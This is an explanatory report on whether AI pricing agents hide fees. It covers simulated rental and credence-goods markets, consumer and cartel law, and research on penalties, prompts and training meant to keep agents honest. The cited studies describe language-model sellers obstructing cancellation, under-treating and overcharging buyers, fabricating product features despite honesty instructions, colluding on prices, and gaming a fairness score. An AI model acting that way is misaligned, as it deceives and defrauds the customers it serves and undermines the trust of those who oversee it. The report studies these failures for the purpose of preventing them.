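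### Sellers with fees to hide

Huang and Xiao's market gives its sellers fees they can hide. Six language-model sellers serve 200 simulated customers, about 40 of whom need to rent a car in any period. A refuelling charge of up to $15 applies if the customer returns the car without a nearly full tank. A pre-ticked add-on costs up to $12 unless the customer cancels it online before a deadline buried deep in the agreement.

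Every period, each seller sees its accounts and a recommendation from its pricing tool. It then sets both fees and a daily rate within 10 percent of the tool's figure. It can show each charge on the listing, in a numbered clause or in an appendix. It can also obstruct cancellation with a phone-only rule, a CAPTCHA or a long series of confirmation screens. If it shows both charges on the listing and doesn't obstruct cancellation, it can display a verified transparency badge. Like a bandit algorithm, the sellers therefore choose among given ways to hide or reveal their terms and don't need to invent any.

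In the main experiment, the sellers mostly chose to be open. On average, 5.6 of the six held the badge, and only about one in 18 obstructed cancellation. Despite the badge, sellers charged at least one of the fees about four times out of five, even after half of the customers had received AI assistants.

A rough calculation shows why openness was more profitable than obstruction. Customers without an assistant cancelled the add-on in time on 36 percent of rentals, so a seller that charged the full $12 and obstructed nothing would collect an average of 0.64 × $12 = $7.68 per rental. Blocking every cancellation would add at most $4.32, less than the roughly $6.50 that the badge was worth to these customers.

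The assistants should have given sellers more reason to obstruct cancellation. Customers with an assistant cancelled in time on 97 percent of rentals, but allowing cancellation only by phone cut that to at most 13 percent. Such a rule would be worth about $10 per assisted rental to the seller, while the badge was worth only about $2 to an assistant. The sellers may have missed this chance to profit because they couldn't see which customers had an assistant. The $8 cost of a customer complaint may also have deterred them.

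Huang and Xiao also tested language-model sellers on customers who didn't read the terms, and half of the shops obstructed cancellation. This is the behavior to expect from a profit-seeking seller once customers stop rewarding openness, and it suggests that the earlier restraint depended more on the buyers than on any commitment to honesty. But the comparison isn't clean, because the non-reading customers followed fixed rules while the others were language models.

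The non-reading customers may be more realistic in this respect. The language-model customers read small print on more than 80 percent of days, whereas Huang and Xiao cite field research in which only 0.1 to 1 percent of shoppers opened the licence terms. Such careful readers make disclosure look more profitable than it is in real shops, so the 5.6 badges are weak evidence that a language model would disclose its terms to human customers.

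### Fees that stayed because they were there

The contract included both fees from the start, so it is hard to say that the sellers discovered a profitable practice. They may have simply kept the default, and some of the results support this explanation.

Huang and Xiao calculated that, given how customers behaved, a new seller without fees could have beaten the standard contract even in markets without assistants. Yet almost no seller in those markets dropped its fees. Sellers followed their pricing tool's advice about fees only about a quarter of the time, and those that overrode it to keep a losing fee were not simply maximising profit.

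When the researchers replaced only the seller model with one from another family, sellers charged no fees 87 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent in the main experiment. All the sellers held the badge, and none obstructed cancellation. The customers and their assistants were the same, so the incentives can't explain the change. A company's choice of model to run its pricing may therefore also determine its fee policy. The experiment included so few model families that it's unclear which behaviour is more typical.

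In six of the markets, the pricing tool set the fees and the original model still controlled everything else. This change raised the share of fee-free cases from 0.19 to 0.89. The sellers knew about it in advance and began to propose the tool's fees 99 percent of the time, so the result shows the effect of an announced rule. Replacing the sellers' fees without telling them might have had a different effect on the choices they still controlled, such as the daily rate.

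A pricing tool doesn't protect customers in every market, because it recommends whatever fees it calculates will be profitable. In another version of the market, where sellers followed the tool but the customers were simple programs, customers paid an average of $12.70 a day in fees before any assistants arrived.

### What the assistants changed

The assistants helped mostly by making sure that customers cancelled on time. Unassisted customers read the terms on most days and still missed the cancellation deadline on 64 percent of rentals. An assistant that could only give advice raised on-time cancellations from 36 to 93 percent, nearly as much as one that was allowed to cancel the add-on for the customer. A seller can therefore earn money from a fee that customers have read about, as long as avoiding it takes some effort at the right time, much as British banks did from overdraft charges.

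Customers with assistants would have saved $13.70 a day if sellers had not reacted. The saving fell to $8.70 once sellers adapted, because sellers raised the daily rate by about $4.40 while cutting their fees. About $3.70 of the remaining saving came from avoiding failed bookings. Unassisted customers sometimes failed to book a car and had to take taxis for $120, and the assistants almost eliminated this problem.

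Economic theory suggests that customers without assistants should lose out, since those who pay the fees subsidise those who avoid them. Huang and Xiao, using programs in place of the language models, forecast a loss of $3.60 a day. In the 30 simulated markets, these customers' spending rose by only $0.38 on average, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of about $0.60 to a rise of $1.30. They paid the higher daily rate but also benefited from lower fees, because sellers couldn't tell who had an assistant and had to cut fees for everyone.

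Customers with assistants spent more when the tool set the fees, averaging $94.70 a day over the whole period, compared with $90.90 when the language models set them. They could no longer save money by avoiding charges that other people paid, and the daily rate had to cover more of the cost of the car.

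## Who is liable when software finds a deceptive practice by itself?

Suppose a regulator objects to the imaginary rental site showing its cleaning fee late. The owner truthfully replies that the software, not anyone at the company, selected that page. This is rarely a defence in consumer law, where liability mostly depends on whether a practice misleads buyers. If the software of two rental sites had instead learned to keep prices high together, the same reply might clear both owners, because cartel law generally requires an agreement.

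### Cartel law and the missing agreement

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits every "contract, combination … or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. A plaintiff has to show that separate companies made an agreement that unreasonably restrained trade, although courts automatically treat price-fixing between competitors as unreasonable. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court said that companies don't break the law merely by recognising their shared interest in high prices and pricing accordingly.

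Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements between companies, decisions by their associations and "concerted practices". It applies only if the conduct could affect trade between member states and has the object or effect of restricting competition. A concerted practice can be much looser than a contract. The EU's Court of Justice defined it in 1972 as companies knowingly substituting practical cooperation for the risks of competition. Companies may still adapt to what they see their rivals doing. The UK's Competition Act 1998 uses nearly the same words for trade within the UK.

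The Q-learners that Calvano and colleagues trained only adapted to each other's prices. If two companies had each installed one without any contact, it would be hard to say what they had agreed on. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm like an employee under the company's direction, so the company is liable for what the algorithm does. That makes the high price the company's own act, but it doesn't show an agreement with anyone else. The FTC can challenge "unfair methods of competition" without proving an agreement, though no court appears to have applied this to software that learned to collude by itself.

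The case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, was easier to bring because people had made the agreements at issue. In August 2024, the US Department of Justice and eight states alleged that competing landlords agreed to give RealPage confidential data about their leases, and that RealPage used the pooled data to recommend rents to all of them. RealPage denied the allegations and in November 2025 agreed to a proposed settlement with no fine or admission of wrongdoing. The settlement would bar the software from using rivals' confidential data when recommending a rent, and would allow training on such data only if the data is at least a year old.

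Competitors don't form an agreement in restraint of trade merely by using the same supplier. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled that Las Vegas hotels' separate licences for the same pricing software did not restrain trade. The software didn't pool the hotels' confidential data. California has since added shared pricing algorithms to its cartel statute, but defines them as having two or more users. Rivals that each train their own software would probably fall outside that definition.

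### What makes a price deceptive

Section 5 of the US FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The tests for both concern the effect on consumers, and intent is not part of either test. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, on a point likely to affect their choice. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh.

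A seller breaks the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive by giving information that is likely to deceive the average consumer, even if every statement is correct, or by hiding important information or providing it too late. The practice must also be likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The directive requires member states to let courts or authorities stop such practices without proof of intention or negligence.

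*CHS Tour Services* (2013) was a dispute between two Austrian travel agencies. One of them, Team4 Travel, told customers in its brochure that it had exclusive rights to certain hotels on certain dates. The hotels had promised this in their contracts but then gave rooms to a competitor, and Team4 didn't know when it sent out the brochure. The Court of Justice held that a misleading statement is unfair whether or not the seller took proper professional care. By the same reasoning, a company whose pricing software misled customers could not defend itself by showing that it had tested the software carefully.

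The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has similar tests and goes further on prices. A seller that presents a product with its price must give the total price, and omitting it is unlawful even if seeing it would not have changed a typical buyer's decision.

When a regulator has to show that a practice affected consumers' decisions, the software may have already collected the evidence. If a bandit compared two pages that differed only in when the fee appeared, its sales records show whether the timing changed what people did.

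### When knowledge still matters

Ignorance may still reduce what a company pays. The FTC can seek civil penalties for breaking one of its rules only if the company actually knew that the conduct was prohibited, or if the circumstances imply that it knew. The rental site's owner would struggle to claim ignorance, because both the fee rule and the page are public.

The FTC has more difficulty getting refunds for consumers when no specific rule or statute applies. In 2021, the Supreme Court decided that the agency can't get them through its power to seek injunctions. It must first win an administrative order and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. If software found a misleading practice that no rule covers, the seller might have to stop using it but be allowed to keep the money it already made.

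Under California's consumer statute, a seller owes no damages if it proves that the violation was an unintentional, genuine error, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent such errors and that it corrected the problem. A company whose software found a deceptive practice might try this defence, but it would have trouble showing reasonable procedures if it rewarded the software only for profit and never checked the pages. Another California law, in force since January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

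British guidance is similar. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says companies are responsible for an AI agent's conduct as they are for an employee's, even if another firm designed or supplied the agent. Fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the guidance isn't legally binding but the statute it explains is.

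The supplier may also be liable, but this is less clear. In 2024, the FTC accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, of giving its customers the means to produce fake reviews. The FTC withdrew the resulting order a year later and said the complaint had not met the requirements of the FTC Act. A seller therefore can't count on shifting liability to the company that built its agent.

### Amazon's clearer pages

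The FTC's case over Amazon's Prime subscription comes closest to showing how a company can select a misleading design by testing. People made every decision, but they judged the designs largely by one number. According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023), Amazon assessed the division that ran Prime by how many subscribers it had.

The FTC alleged that Amazon interrupted shoppers at checkout with a page whose large orange button offered free two-day shipping. Clicking it enrolled them in Prime, and the link to decline was much less conspicuous. In 2018, staff tested a version of the page with a button that named the 30-day free trial, a plain "No Thanks" option, and a price and renewal notice outside the small print. The changes reduced sign-ups, and the Prime division abandoned them.

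A separate design group wanted to keep the clearer version. Amazon judged that group partly by how many customer frustrations it eliminated, so the two groups could draw opposite conclusions from the same test. When they took the dispute to a senior executive in 2019, he allegedly allowed improvements only "while not hurting signups".

Amazon introduced a clearer page across the United States in September 2020. Subscriptions fell, and by November it was clear that Prime would miss its financial goals. Executives then restored the earlier design. The sizes of the falls are blacked out in the public version of the complaint. An internal memorandum called the company's approach short-sighted because its experiments had focused on sign-ups and paid members, and proposed considering customers' trust and the value of the brand instead. A bandit algorithm rewarded only for sign-ups would also fail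 to account for trust and brand value.

The complaint also describes a cancellation process that Amazon named "Iliad". Canceling on a computer took at least six clicks from the main website, and Amazon measured the process by how many cancellations it prevented.

All of this is the FTC's account, and the court decided only part of the case. According to the final order, reproduced in OpenClassActions' *Amazon FTC settlement information*, the judge found on 17 September 2025 that a federal law on online subscriptions applied to Prime, and that Amazon had broken it by taking customers' billing details before disclosing all the important terms. The judge also found that two executives had the authority to control the enrolment and cancellation pages. According to Courthouse News, the judge thought no reasonable jury could side with Amazon on when it collected billing details. The billing finding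 depended on the sequence of steps at checkout, not on anyone's motive, so it would presumably have been the same if software had arranged the page.

A jury trial on the remaining issues began on 22 September, and the parties settled on its fourth day, according to Goodwin's *FTC settles with Amazon over enrollment and cancellation processes for Prime memberships* (2025). The jury therefore never decided whether Amazon had knowingly tricked its customers. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, which the FTC says cover an estimated 35 million consumers. It must also give shoppers a clear button to decline Prime and let members cancel easily by the method they used to join. Neither the company nor the executives admitted guilt, according to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025).

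### Ticketmaster's displayed prices

In September 2025, the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent, Live Nation, over drip pricing, along with claims about ticket resale. They alleged that Ticketmaster advertised prices that left out mandatory fees of up to 44 percent of the ticket's cost and added the fees only at the end. The fees came to $16.4 billion between 2019 and 2024. The FTC also alleged that executives deliberately kept this approach after internal research found that people were less likely to buy when they saw the true cost upfront. StubHub had found the same effect.

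Live Nation asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the pricing claims stretch Section 5 too far, according to Bloomberg Law's *Dual Ticketmaster Cases Signal an Integrated Enforcement Model*. In September 2026, a judge ruled that the company must face the lawsuit (Houghton, 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*). Such a ruling means only that the allegations would break the law if they were true, not that Ticketmaster deceived anyone.

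Both complaints rely heavily on memos and emails in which employees discuss the problem. A shop run by software might produce test results but no such memos. The FTC could still prove deception from the pages, but would find it harder to show what the managers knew.

### Which prices have to include every fee

General deception law leaves room to argue about whether a fee revealed late in a purchase misleads people. Price-display rules remove most of that argument, but their coverage varies.

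| Rule | Covers | What the first price may leave out | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fee rule | Live-event tickets and short-term lodging | Government charges, shipping and optional extras | May 2025 |
| California's SB 478 | Most consumer goods and services | Government taxes and fees, and reasonable shipping | July 2024 |
| UK total-price rule | Consumer products generally | Optional extras, and charges the seller can't reasonably work out in advance | April 2025 |

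The FTC originally proposed a rule for almost the whole economy but narrowed it to tickets and lodging before adopting it in December 2024. In other industries, it has to rely on its general powers or other statutes. It used them in November against Stream Auto Outlet, a New York car dealership group, which settled claims that its advertised prices deceived buyers (FTC, 2026). The bill-payment service Doxo also settled a case that was partly about misleading fees (Law360, *Doxo To Pay FTC $2.1M Over Misleading Ads And Fees*).

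California's law is broader, but a later amendment lets restaurants list compulsory service charges separately if they display them clearly. The law also exempts shipping, so software that controls both the product price and the delivery charge could move $5 from the product price to the delivery charge. This would lower the first price shown without breaking the rule, as long as the delivery charge was still reasonable. In Britain, the same change would be unlawful if the buyer couldn't avoid paying for delivery. *CMA tells online retailers to show mandatory delivery fees* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the CMA reminded online retailers of this in November.

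All three rules concern compulsory charges. The hotel's avoidable parking fee and ink for a printer would usually count as optional extras. Software could still profit from hiding these charges without breaking an all-in price rule, though general deception law might apply.

The CMA can now fine companies without going to court. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that it opened its first eight cases on online pricing in November 2025 and had settled seven by October 2026. The three most recent settlements, with Gold's Gym, Wayfair and Buy It Direct, brought penalties of more than £6 million and £440,000 for customers. A company that settles under the CMA's procedure has to admit the infringement in return for a lower fine, so these cases established more than Amazon's settlement did.

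StubHub's British site was also among the eight. *StubHub stung for nearly £900k* (Young, 2026) reports that the CMA fined it nearly £900,000 for drip pricing and ordered refunds for more than 50,000 fans. The site is separate from the business that ran the 2015 experiment, because the CMA made the ticket company viagogo sell StubHub's operations outside North America after viagogo bought StubHub in 2020.

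The remaining case is against viagogo, which didn't seek a settlement. On 19 November 2026, the CMA (2026) provisionally found that the company had added compulsory taxes and booking fees late in the purchase. Viagogo can respond, inspect the evidence and attend a hearing before a final decision, which it can appeal. The CMA warns against assuming that viagogo has broken the law. Newer investigations are at an earlier stage, including those into Trainline and Virgin Atlantic described in *Trainline and Virgin Atlantic face watchdog's 'drip pricing' probe* (Norman, 2026). The CMA has made no findings in three more cases involving gym and travel companies, according to *UK Watchdog Opens Pricing Investigations Into Gym and Travel Firms* (EconoTimes, 2026).

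The EU combines its general directive with narrower rules. Airlines must include all unavoidable and foreseeable charges in any fare they show, and online sellers can't use pre-ticked boxes to charge for extras. The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with dark patterns and other online practices, and its 2026 work programme scheduled a proposal for the end of that year. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so any new duties are probably years away.

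### Prices that differ from one buyer to the next

American regulators have lately paid more attention to personalised prices, which a seller sets using data about the individual buyer. In August 2026 the FTC proposed a policy that would require companies to disclose clearly that they personalise prices and which types of data they use. *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing* (Durbin, 2026) reports that the FTC's chairman said the agency has no authority to ban the practice in all circumstances. The FTC asked for comments within 30 days. Even a final policy statement would only explain how the FTC interprets existing law.

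Some groups want more than disclosure. Center for American Progress' *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* (2026) calls for limits on harmful uses of personal data, and EPIC, a privacy organisation, has joined consumer groups in asking the FTC to treat the practice as unfair. WilmerHale's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026) describes algorithmic and personalised pricing as a continuing priority for state regulators and legislatures. Since November 2025, New York has required sellers to tell customers when an algorithm used their personal data to set a price.

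These measures may not cover the contextual bandit that reveals a fee late only to visitors who tend to overlook it. Everyone pays the same $100 in total, so the seller could argue that it hasn't personalised the price. A disclosure duty also depends on the company knowing what its software is doing. If the software has learned which data to use, the company would have to examine the software's behaviour to write an accurate notice.

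### No case yet about a practice that software found

No public enforcement case in the US, EU or UK appears to concern a deceptive practice that an autonomous agent found by itself. In the Amazon case, staff designed the pages and executives decided which to keep. The FTC says that executives in the Ticketmaster case knowingly continued their approach. RealPage's software recommended rents, but the government's case was about landlords sharing data.

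The closest decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in Canada. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal disagreed. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800. Nothing suggests that the chatbot was pursuing a profit or had learned that the false answer sold tickets. The decision also rested on negligence, so it doesn't settle whether a company is liable when it took care and its software misled people anyway.

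There may already be an unrecognised case of software finding a deceptive practice by itself. To prove drip pricing, the CMA must show what customers saw and when, but not whether an employee or a bandit algorithm chose the page. This gives investigators little reason to find out how the practice began, or companies that settle to tell them.

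## Which objectives and instructions keep an agent honest about prices?

A company that is liable for its software's pricing has good reason to stop the software from hiding fees. It can make the software count costs that arise after the sale, penalise it for hidden fees, or take away its means of hiding them. If the software is a language model, the company can also instruct or train it to be honest. No published study appears to have compared how well these controls prevent hidden fees, and much of the evidence therefore comes from experiments on other kinds of dishonesty.

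### Counting refunds and repeat custom

In the earlier two-page example, a bandit earned $1.00 per visitor by showing the full $100 price upfront and $1.14 by holding back $20 of it until checkout. Counting refunds and lost repeat business changes its choice only if a sale with the held-back fee costs the company at least $2.46 more in the long run than a sale at the upfront price. If customers pay the fee and come back anyway, as StubHub's did, hiding it remains profitable over a longer horizon.

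Measuring results over a longer period might strengthen the case for showing fees only at checkout. Blake and colleagues found that after StubHub did this across its whole site, resellers began to list better seats. StubHub charges a percentage fee, so it earns more on expensive tickets, a gain the two-week test couldn't capture.

### A penalty for each hidden dollar

Suppose the company instead subtracts w dollars from the software's reward for every dollar a customer pays beyond the first price shown. The late-fee page sells to 5.7 percent of visitors, and each sale earns $20 and hides $20, so its score per visitor becomes

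0.057 × ($20 − $20w) = $1.14 × (1 − w)

The all-in page still scores $1.00, which is the higher score once w exceeds 0.14/1.14, or about 0.12. The company then gives up the extra 14 cents per visitor that hiding the fee would have earned, though it doesn't pay the penalty itself to anyone.

The threshold differs from seller to seller. If the margin on each sale is m, the hidden amount is h and hiding it raises sales by a fraction u, the honest page wins when

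w > (m/h) × u/(1 + u)

With a margin of $50 instead of $20, the penalty would have to exceed about 0.31, because each extra sale is worth more.

A penalty just above the threshold would be slow to work. At w = 0.13, the all-in page outscores the late-fee page by less than one cent per visitor, and an ordinary A/B test would need about four million visitors to each page to detect the difference. It would need about 33,000 at w = 0.2 and about 1,000 at w = 0.5.

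A threshold based on the average visitor can also fail to protect the visitors who are easiest to mislead. If hiding the fee raises purchases from 5 to 6 percent in one group, the threshold for that group is about 0.17. A contextual bandit with a penalty of 0.15 would show most visitors the full price but keep hiding the fee from this group.

### Where the obfuscation goes instead

Suppose the software can also choose a third page, which shows the full $100 from the start but sells an unusual pack size, like the ibuprofen on Amazon, that visitors can't easily compare with what other shops sell. If 5.5 percent of visitors buy from this page, it makes $1.10 per visitor. Without a penalty, the software chooses the late-fee page. Once w exceeds about 0.04, it switches to the odd pack size. Raising the penalty further won't move it to the plain page, because the odd-pack page doesn't hide any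 of the price.

A longer horizon doesn't help either, since customers who never learn there was a better offer don't ask for a refund. The table uses invented figures to compare the controls. A late-fee sale costs the company $4 later, an odd-pack sale costs it nothing later, and buyers on either page lose an average of $4 compared with the best offer they could have found.

| Control | Plain all-in page | Late-fee page | Odd-pack page | Software's choice |
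|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.00 | $1.14 | $1.10 | Late fee |
| Count later costs | $1.00 | $0.91 | $1.10 | Odd pack |
| Penalty of 0.2 per hidden dollar | $1.00 | $0.91 | $1.10 | Odd pack |
| Remove the late-fee page | $1.00 | – | $1.10 | Odd pack |
| Subtract buyers' losses | $1.00 | $0.91 | $0.88 | Plain all-in |

Removing the late-fee page is still worthwhile. Unlike a penalty, it requires no estimate of how customers respond, and no amount of profit can outweigh it. But this approach works only on practices that somebody has thought of.

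Subtracting buyers' losses from the agent's reward covers practices that nobody listed, but the company then has to estimate what each buyer could have got elsewhere. *FairMarket-RL* (2025) uses a rougher measure in a simulated peer-to-peer market. After each run, a language model scores the outcome from 0 to 1 for fairness to buyers, and the seller receives a bonus based on that score. The model might give a low score for an odd pack size even without a specific rule against it. But the seller could also learn to raise its score without serving buyers better, much as the shopping assistants trained on immediate approval learned to please customers who hadn't yet seen what they had bought.

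Language models trained on profit can do harm that a simple check doesn't cover. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to bargain over everyday goods such as rice and soap. In each round, the buyer and seller both sent a message and a price offer, and the trained agent's reward was its share of the gains from the deal. Training only the seller lowered its honesty, as rated by another language model, by up to 0.72 points on a scale from 0 to 4. In one version, the average price rose above the most the buyer could afford, so the buyer lost money on average.

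When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained one model to play both roles, its messages remained much the same bland pleasantries as before, but its offers went past the other side's limit. A filter applied only to the messages would have missed this. The researchers hadn't penalised dishonest wording, though, so the experiment doesn't show that a penalty would shift the harm from the messages to the offers.

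### Sellers that know more than their buyers

The operator of a prompted language model can change its goal directly. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, tested four goals in a market where four GPT-5.1 sellers compete for four GPT-5.1 buyers. Each buyer is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and only the seller can tell which, as a garage knows more than a driver about what is wrong with a car.

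A buyer has either a big problem or a small one. An expensive treatment costs the seller $6 and can fix either problem, while a cheap one costs $2 and fixes only the small problem. The buyer gains $10 if the treatment works but must pay the seller whether or not it does. Buyers who stay out of the market get $1.60. A seller can cheat by under-treating a big problem, over-treating a small one, or charging the expensive price for the cheap treatment.

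Erlei and Meub compared three markets. The first had no rules. In the second, buyers could verify the treatment, so the seller had to charge the matching price. In the third, sellers were liable, so they had to fix the problem. The prompt either gave sellers no goal or told them to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, or to maximise both sides' combined payoff.

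In 600 single-round markets, sellers with no stated goal planned to cheat just as self-interested ones did. With no rules, both always intended to provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Sellers with the other two goals rarely planned fraud, though those concerned with fairness sometimes planned to over-treat. Liability ended under-treatment and brought every buyer into the market, but self-interested sellers and those with no stated goal still overcharged when they could.

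Other markets lasted 16 rounds, and in some of them buyers could recognise a seller that had treated them before. The next table shows how often sellers under-treated big problems. The figures for people come from a 2011 laboratory experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter with nearly the same design.

| Seller's goal | No rules | Recognisable sellers | Verification | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
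| None stated | 99.8% | 86.7% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Own payoff | 100% | 100% | 97.0% | 100% |
| Fairness | 1.7% | 4.6% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Combined payoff | 6.4% | 3.4% | 3.3% | 12.5% |
| People | 73% | 64% | 53% | 36% |

The prospect of repeat business did not make self-interested sellers honest. Buyers chose mostly by price and kept returning to sellers that had cheated them, so sellers lost little future business by cheating. Human customers might be less likely to return.

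Verification works like removing a hidden-fee action, since it stops sellers from overcharging. Yet sellers with no goal or a selfish one still under-treated almost every big problem. In theory, competition should have led them to set prices that made both treatments equally profitable, which would have removed the reason to cheat. But sellers mostly didn't set such prices, and buyers didn't look for them. Liability worked better because it ruled out under-treatment, the fraud that destroys value, and left only frauds that mostly transfer money from buyers to sellers or waste some of it.

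The more generous goals also caused problems. Sellers concerned with fairness often gave buyers with small problems the expensive treatment. Buyers gain more from the cheap treatment when it works, so over-treating them evened out the two sides' earnings. A model with a similar goal in a shop might add extras that customers don't need. Sellers told to maximise the combined payoff set prices so low that, without rules, they lost an average of $0.82 per round.

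With verification, however, fair sellers earned $0.85 per round, compared with $0.69 for sellers with no stated goal and $0.54 for self-interested ones, because buyers paid them more than twice as much per treatment. All four sellers in a market had the same goal, so this doesn't show that a fair seller would do well against dishonest rivals.

Taken literally, the goal of maximising the combined payoff gives a seller no reason to avoid overcharging, which only moves money from the buyer to the seller. Yet GPT-5.1 overcharged in only about 7 percent of cases, possibly because it interpreted the instruction as a general call to treat buyers decently. A bandit algorithm rewarded with the combined surplus would not learn to avoid overcharging, because its reward would be the same whoever got the money.

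The prompt for sellers without a stated goal wasn't neutral, either. In markets without liability, Erlei and Meub reminded sellers that they had no legal obligation to solve the buyer's problem and told them to find a strategy for the game. These instructions may have introduced the idea of cheating. The study also used only one model.

### Adding a second goal to profit

Companies are more likely to ask a sales agent for profit and add a caution than to tell it to care only about fairness. So's experiment suggests that the caution may achieve little, though it concerns safety reports rather than prices. In one document, workplace injuries rise from one to two to four over three quarters, and the company's safety coordinator says they are still below the threshold for telling the board. The model has to decide whether to accept that reassurance.

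The profit paragraph raised the share of dismissed risks by an average of 6.8 percentage points over 3,600 trials, but the effect varied widely between models. The increase was more than 15 points for o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini and about 12 for DeepSeek-R1, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B showed almost no change. A second version of the paragraph, which spelled out the consequences of missing a real hazard, still raised dismissals by 5.4 points on average.

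In So's further study of different goals, "profit plus safety" raised dismissals by 6.4 points, against 8.3 for profit alone. With 360 trials per goal, chance could easily produce a difference of 1.9 points, so adding safety may not have helped. "Reasonable diligence" raised dismissals by 6.1 points. Safety as the only goal made the models no more cautious than having no goal, so the improvement came from leaving out profit.

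The models acknowledged the risk in more than 99 percent of their reasoning traces, with or without a profit goal. The goal raised the share of traces that used profit to justify dismissing the risk from 24 to 36 percent, and lowered the share that used it to justify telling the board from 56 to 46 percent. A pricing model could likewise note that customers may miss a fee in small print, then decide that the display is clear enough.

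When the danger was obvious, So found no effect because every model reported it. A profit goal may therefore matter more for borderline fee displays than for plainly unlawful ones. In a small follow-up, giving o4-mini more time to reason cut the effect from about 20 points to 3. A company could cheaply test whether this also works on its own agent.

Direct instructions to be honest also work poorly when the prompt pushes the model to win. El and Zou's models sometimes misrepresented products despite being told to stay true to the description. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, found much higher rates of false claims when language-model merchants wrote listings to compete with rivals. Even when the merchants were told to be honest, 63 to 80 percent of the features they added to a listing were unsupported by the product's full record. The researchers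 had withheld some true features from the merchants, so some of the false claims may have been wrong guesses.

The six wordings of the instruction tested included a polite request, a strict order and a checklist. Only a warning that lying would damage the merchant's reputation made a large difference, and only for two of the four models. With that warning, GPT-4.1-mini still fabricated 48 percent of its additions and Gemini 2.5 Flash 43 percent, while the rates for Llama and Gemma stayed above 70 percent.

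Actual losses did not automatically make the merchants honest either. When complaints lowered a merchant's rating and sales, its listings barely changed. Fabrication fell to between 6 and 31 percent when Yang and colleagues also used a short note, after the rating had fallen, to ask the merchant to reconsider what might have caused the drop, without mentioning honesty. When the researchers instead explained the link between lying, reputation and sales in every round, the merchants wrote about correcting themselves but still made up about half of what they added.

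A penalty therefore works differently on a prompted model than on a bandit, which moves toward the higher score. The model has to connect the loss with what it did. That may be easier when it sets prices and sees the profit from each one. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), a penalty on profits brought DeepSeek-V3.1's prices close to the competitive level, even though the sellers didn't know the rule. Warnings in the prompt helped less. These results are based on seven runs per condition.

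### Training against other market failures

A company can also train a model toward a goal other than profit. Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 this way for two market failures in *Agent Bazaar*. In the first, five firms sell the same product and undercut one another until they sell below cost and go bankrupt. In the second, one dishonest principal runs several seller accounts that advertise poor used cars as good ones, and replaces an account when its reputation collapses.

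Fewer firms went bankrupt in easier markets when their prompts told them never to sell below cost and not to follow rivals' price cuts. But when customers compared all five firms, more than 65 percent of firms still failed, even if every firm had the prompt. Training worked better, raising the market stability score, which runs from 0 to 1, from 0.39 to 0.64. It also raised the survival rate of untrained competitors from zero to 68 percent.

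In the used-car market, the trained agent was a buyer, so the result is not evidence about how to make a seller honest. The agent detected 92 percent of the fraudulent accounts' listings, up from 88 percent before training, and bought from those accounts 11 percent of the time.

Karten and colleagues combine stability, fraud detection, welfare and profit in one score. Training raised their model's score from 0.47 to 0.79, the highest of the 20 models tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.38. But theirs was the only model trained in the markets used for scoring. The experiment shows that training on a specific goal can work when prompting fails and using a larger model doesn't help.

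None of this makes a seller honest about fees. The welfare part of the score is the market's survival rate, so a firm could hide charges from every customer and still score well. Some of the trained behaviour may cost customers money. Prices settled near $2 for a product that cost $1 to supply, and a firm that refuses to follow price cuts helps its rivals keep their prices up. To train a seller not to hide fees, researchers would have to include buyers' losses from hidden fees in the reward.

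### Guardrails that only appear to work

A company might test one of these controls, see better results and credit the wrong cause. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Guardrails Look Effective*, found this problem in their own simulation of hotel bookings, in which language models played buyers and sellers. One of their two rules barred sellers from asking about a buyer's budget or urgency. The other barred sellers from including extras such as breakfast or a better view in the basic price, so buyers could decline them.

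Total welfare, the combined gain to buyers and sellers, was higher with the rules by 87.4, 35.0 and 28.8 units for the small, medium and large versions of the model. But sellers with the rules also used a different format, which could have helped buyers even if the rules had no effect. These sellers listed a basic price and separate extras, and the buyer's software picked the best combination. Sellers without the rules could offer only one complete package, which the buyer had to accept or reject.

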